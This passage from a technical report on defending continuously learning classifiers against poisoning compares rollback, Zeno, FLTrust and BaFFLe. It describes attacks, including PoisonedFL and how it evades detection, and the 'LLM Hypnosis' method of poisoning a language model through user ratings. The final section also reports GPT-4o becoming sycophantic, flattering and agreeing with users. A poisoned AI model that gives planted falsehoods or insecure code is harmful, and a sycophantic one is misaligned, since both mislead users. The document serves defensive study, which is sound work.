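The limit works only as well as the operator can tell sources apart. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) note in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that an attacker can use Android emulators on a laptop to simulate many phones. A banned source may also come back. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes attacks in which hostile devices disconnect and rejoin with a new strategy. The operator can make this harder by capping the combined share of the window that comes from recently created accounts, but honest new users would share that cap with the attacker.

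### Saving models for rollback

When the score on the audited set gets worse, the operator needs an earlier model to return to. Pawlak and colleagues save one copy of the model before each task. A model that updates continuously has no task boundaries to mark when to save a copy, and the attack may have begun long before the score got worse. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, for example, the attacker prepared the model over 1,000 updates.

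To save space, the operator can keep only copies of the model whose ages roughly double: one update old, then two, four, eight and so on up to 1,024. For a 10-megabyte model, these 11 copies take up 110 megabytes, while saving a copy after each of the 1,024 updates would take about 10 gigabytes.

After an alarm, the operator scores every saved copy on the same 1,500 audited messages and restores the newest one that does well. Using the same messages for every copy makes the comparison fairly precise. If 3% of the messages are ones that only the damaged version gets wrong, and 1% are ones that only the older version gets wrong, the error rates differ by two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points.

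If the attack began 600 updates ago, the newest undamaged copy of the model may be 1,024 updates old, and restoring it also discards 424 updates from before the attack. The operator can recover what the model had learned by retraining it on stored samples, after removing those from suspect sources so that retraining doesn't repeat the attack. The operator therefore has to keep samples for at least as long as it might take to discover an attack, which may be difficult if the samples contain private mail.

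Rollback also depends on an alarm. If a backdoor doesn't affect the audited score, it may go unnoticed until every saved copy contains it.

### Scoring updates on a small trusted dataset

Researchers have built similar defences for federated learning, where a central server combines updates from many devices. An attacker who controls a device can send any update, without having to produce it from training data. NIST's taxonomy calls this model poisoning. The attacker has more power than one who can only add samples to a stream, but the server can inspect each device's update separately.

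Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each update on a few trusted samples. For an update u, the score is

L(θ) − L(θ − ηu) − ρ‖u‖²

where L is the average loss on the trusted samples. The first two terms measure how much the update would reduce the loss, and the last is a small penalty for large updates. Suppose the current loss is 2.00 and ρ is 0.0005. An update with a squared length of 10 that lowers the loss to 1.95 scores 0.045. One of the same length that raises the loss to 2.06 scores −0.065. The server ranks the updates, drops the b lowest and averages the rest.

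The server draws the trusted samples after the updates have arrived, so attackers can't tailor an update to them. The proof that training converges allows any kind of faulty update and needs only one honest device, but it assumes that the trusted samples represent the honest data and that b, the number of updates the server drops, is at least the number of faulty devices. If 12 of 20 devices are faulty and the server drops only eight updates, at least four of the 12 updates it keeps come from faulty devices.

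Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 devices, 8 or 12 of them faulty, using four trusted samples in each round. The faulty devices either trained on false labels or sent the reverse of the correct update. With 12 devices sending reversed updates, Zeno was the only method tested that kept training from collapsing. Even one trusted sample per round worked, because errors in the ranking tend to even out over many rounds. However, these experiments did not include faulty devices that tried to evade Zeno's scoring.

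At four samples a round, an operator whose staff label 50 messages a day could run only 12 rounds a day without reusing a message. Drawing the four at random from the 1,500 audited messages would allow more rounds and still keep the choice unpredictable.

### Using trusted data to set a direction

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use a trusted dataset differently. The server trains on its own clean data, which they call the root dataset, and compares the direction of each device's update with its own. If g₀ is the server's update and gᵢ is the update from device i, the trust score is

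TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server ignores updates with a negative cosine. It rescales the others to the length of its own update and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). An honest device sends (0.8, 0.6), which gets a trust score of 0.8. One attacker sends (−10, 0), which scores zero. A second attacker sends (6, −8), which scores 0.6 and is scaled down to (0.6, −0.8). The weighted average is (0.71, 0). A plain average of the three updates would have been (−1.07, −2.47), so the defence prevents much greater damage. But the second attacker still has 43% of the weight and cancels the honest device's entire contribution to the second parameter.

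The trusted data, called the root dataset, was more useful for judging other updates than for training. It had only 100 examples in most tests, too few to train a good model alone. On one version of MNIST, training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Giving the server's own update full weight in the average raised the error rate to 94% under an attack designed for FLTrust.

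Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of devices hostile. Under attacks meant to cause general errors, its error rate was at most four percentage points above that of ordinary federated averaging with no attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack designed for FLTrust raised its error rate from 18% to 20%, while the same attack raised ordinary averaging's error rate from 16% to 90%. A backdoor attack on FLTrust succeeded at most 3% of the time. FLTrust withstood the attacks designed for it with about 40% to 60% of devices hostile, depending on the dataset.

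The root dataset has to resemble the honest data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. There were ten classes, so a 10% share is balanced. The table shows the error rates. In the attacked cases, 20% of devices were malicious.

| Share of the root dataset from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
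|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When 60% of the root dataset came from one class, the CIFAR-10 model looked almost normal until someone attacked it. An outdated clean set could cause the same problem, since it contains too many of some kinds of message and too few of others. Its operator might see good scores until an attack reveals the weakness, which is a strong reason to refresh the set even when nothing seems wrong.

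Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset contains poison, which could come from the web or an insider. They suggest having a company's employees create the data, as Google's staff could by typing on its Gboard keyboard.

An online learner could apply the same idea to single samples by comparing each sample's gradient with the gradient on the audited set. A false report about an invoice would get no weight if the audited set contained similar invoices with correct labels. An honest report about a completely new kind of phishing would probably get little weight too, because it would share few words with the samples in the set.

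### Comparing an update with recent models

In BaFFLe, randomly chosen clients judge each new model against recently accepted ones. The accepted models work like a rolling window of models instead of samples.

The length of the model history matters, as it does with other windows. Andreina and colleagues tried histories of 10, 20 and 30 models. On a large collection of handwritten characters, BaFFLe missed every attack with a history of 10 and none with 20. On CIFAR-10, a history of 30 was too long, and clients voting without the server missed 20% to 60% of attacks, depending on how the data was divided. The older part of that history probably contained more unusual but honest changes, which made a poisoned update stand out less.

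Hostile clients can also vote to approve a poisoned model, or to reject a good one and stop the training. Andreina and colleagues estimate that a panel of ten can tolerate three hostile members, after allowing for honest clients whose data doesn't reveal the attack. In their experiments, a single client submitted the poison, and they did not simulate hostile voters.

The history has to begin with models the operator trusts. Andreina and colleagues tested attacks made before the checks started. Backdoors planted in rounds 100 and 300 faded on their own because the model was still changing fast, quickly on CIFAR-10 and more slowly on the handwriting data. After the checks began in round 530, BaFFLe missed only one attack. A mature model might keep an early backdoor much longer.

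BaFFLe creates more overhead for the clients than for the server. Each selected client has to download the 20 or so earlier models, which total about 200 megabytes in the experiment, or 20 megabytes with compression. But the server never needs to see an individual client's update, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the combined update. Zeno and FLTrust, by contrast, have to inspect each client's update.

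| Method | Reference | Hostile devices in the tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno | 4 trusted samples a round | 8 or 12 of 20 | Kept learning even with a hostile majority |
| FLTrust | 100 trusted examples | 20%, and about 40–60% in harder tests | Error at most 4 points above normal with 20% hostile |
| BaFFLe | About 20 accepted models and the clients' own data | 1 submitting poison | Caught every attack in the main test, with 2–3% false alarms when clients voted alone |

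The results aren't directly comparable because Zeno was tested against simple faults, FLTrust against attacks designed to defeat it, and BaFFLe against backdoors that left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. BaFFLe accepts each model partly because it resembles the last few, so an attacker who changed the model's errors slightly in every round might gradually shift what the clients accept as normal. Including a fixed older model in the comparison would make this harder.

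### Later tests and attacks

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences, including FLTrust but not Zeno or BaFFLe, against 15 attacks under the same conditions. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy against model poisoning, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. The next best defence reached 83.3% and 69.8%, and plain averaging reached 62.4% and 57.2%.

FLTrust's advantage was largest when the devices held different kinds of data, as real phones do. It averaged about 80% accuracy in that setting, compared with about 66% for the next best defences. Most of the other defences look for updates that differ from the majority, which works badly when honest updates also differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's success to server data drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data, a condition that an ageing clean set fails to meet.

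The trusted data helped less against targeted attacks and backdoors. On MNIST, these attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against FLTrust, compared with 76.7% against plain averaging. FLTrust's rate was the lowest of any defence, but it was well above the 3% maximum that Cao and colleagues found with a single type of backdoor attack.

In 2024, before this comparison appeared, Xie, Fang and Gong found that the attacks researchers used to test such defences often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, partly undoing the damage. In one test on MNIST, an existing attack reversed direction on more than 35% of the parameters from round to round. PoisonedFL, the attack Xie, Fang and Gong designed, picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and pushes that way in every round. If the model doesn't move as intended, the fake devices send smaller updates until the server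 stops filtering them out.

Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences, including FLTrust, and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. The attacker needed no knowledge of honest devices' data or of the defence. The researchers also designed a detector that looked for the attack's unusually consistent direction across rounds, but they could evade it by randomly reversing a small part of that direction in each round.

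*XFED* (2026) reported better results for FLTrust. With a balanced root dataset, FLTrust withstood all the model poisoning attacks the paper considered, although a biased dataset again made it less accurate and more vulnerable. The two papers' results may differ because they used different attacks and settings. Operators shouldn't rely on FLTrust alone until the difference is explained.

PoisonedFL succeeds through many small steps, each of which can pass a check on a single round. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* criticises round-by-round checks for the same weakness against backdoors that several devices plant over time. But the accumulated damage from PoisonedFL would show up clearly in regular tests on audited data, because the model makes many more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The operator could then recover by restoring an old enough saved model,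 though the attacker could start again.

### Tests before release

Operators who update a model in batches can test each version before deploying it. Bursztein's "golden dataset", described earlier, is a fixed test set for this purpose. He also recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same live traffic and comparing their decisions. The fixed set can reveal that the new version misclassifies examples the model used to get right, while the comparison shows which current messages the two versions classify differently. Staff only have to inspect those messages, so neither check requires labels for all the new mail.

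A fixed release set and a monthly audited set can be used together. The fixed set can keep every confirmed attack indefinitely, including rare ones that a random sample would miss. The audited set measures how accurately the model classifies this month's mail. If a new version does worse on the fixed set but better on the audited one, staff can check whether the old labels are still correct before rejecting it.

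Official guidance concentrates on protecting the data. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom treat poisoned data and drift as two of the main risks to AI data. They recommend tracking where data came from, detecting changes with cryptographic hashes and authenticating revisions with digital signatures. These measures suit a stored clean set and saved models, which should never change without the operator's knowledge. They do much less for a rolling window, because a valid signature on a spam report proves which account sent it but not whether the report is true.

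### Language models that learn from feedback

Companies also train language models on user ratings, which can mislead a model even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

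OpenAI's offline tests, which play the role of a clean set, gave good results, and so did a trial with a small group of users, which provided recent data. But the offline tests did not measure sycophancy, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. Combining trusted and recent data doesn't help if neither measures the behaviour that has gone wrong. Rollback worked because OpenAI still had the previous version and users had noticed the problem quickly.

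An attacker can use the same ratings deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires only the ability to write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a harmless answer and a poisoned one, such as a false statement or insecure code, then approves the poisoned answer or disapproves of the harmless one, depending on which appears. After training on this feedback, the model becomes more likely to give the poisoned answer to people who never used the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this method to make models produce invented facts, fake financial news and code with security flaws.

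A general release test would probably miss one planted fact. An audit has a better chance of catching it if staff read the whole conversation, because a prompt that tells the model to pick between two prepared answers looks suspicious, while a thumbs-up alone does not. But with millions of ratings, a random sample of 50 a day would almost never include the attacker's. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would force the attacker to open more accounts, and holding the ratings back would give the operator time to look for groups of accounts that approve the same unusual claim.
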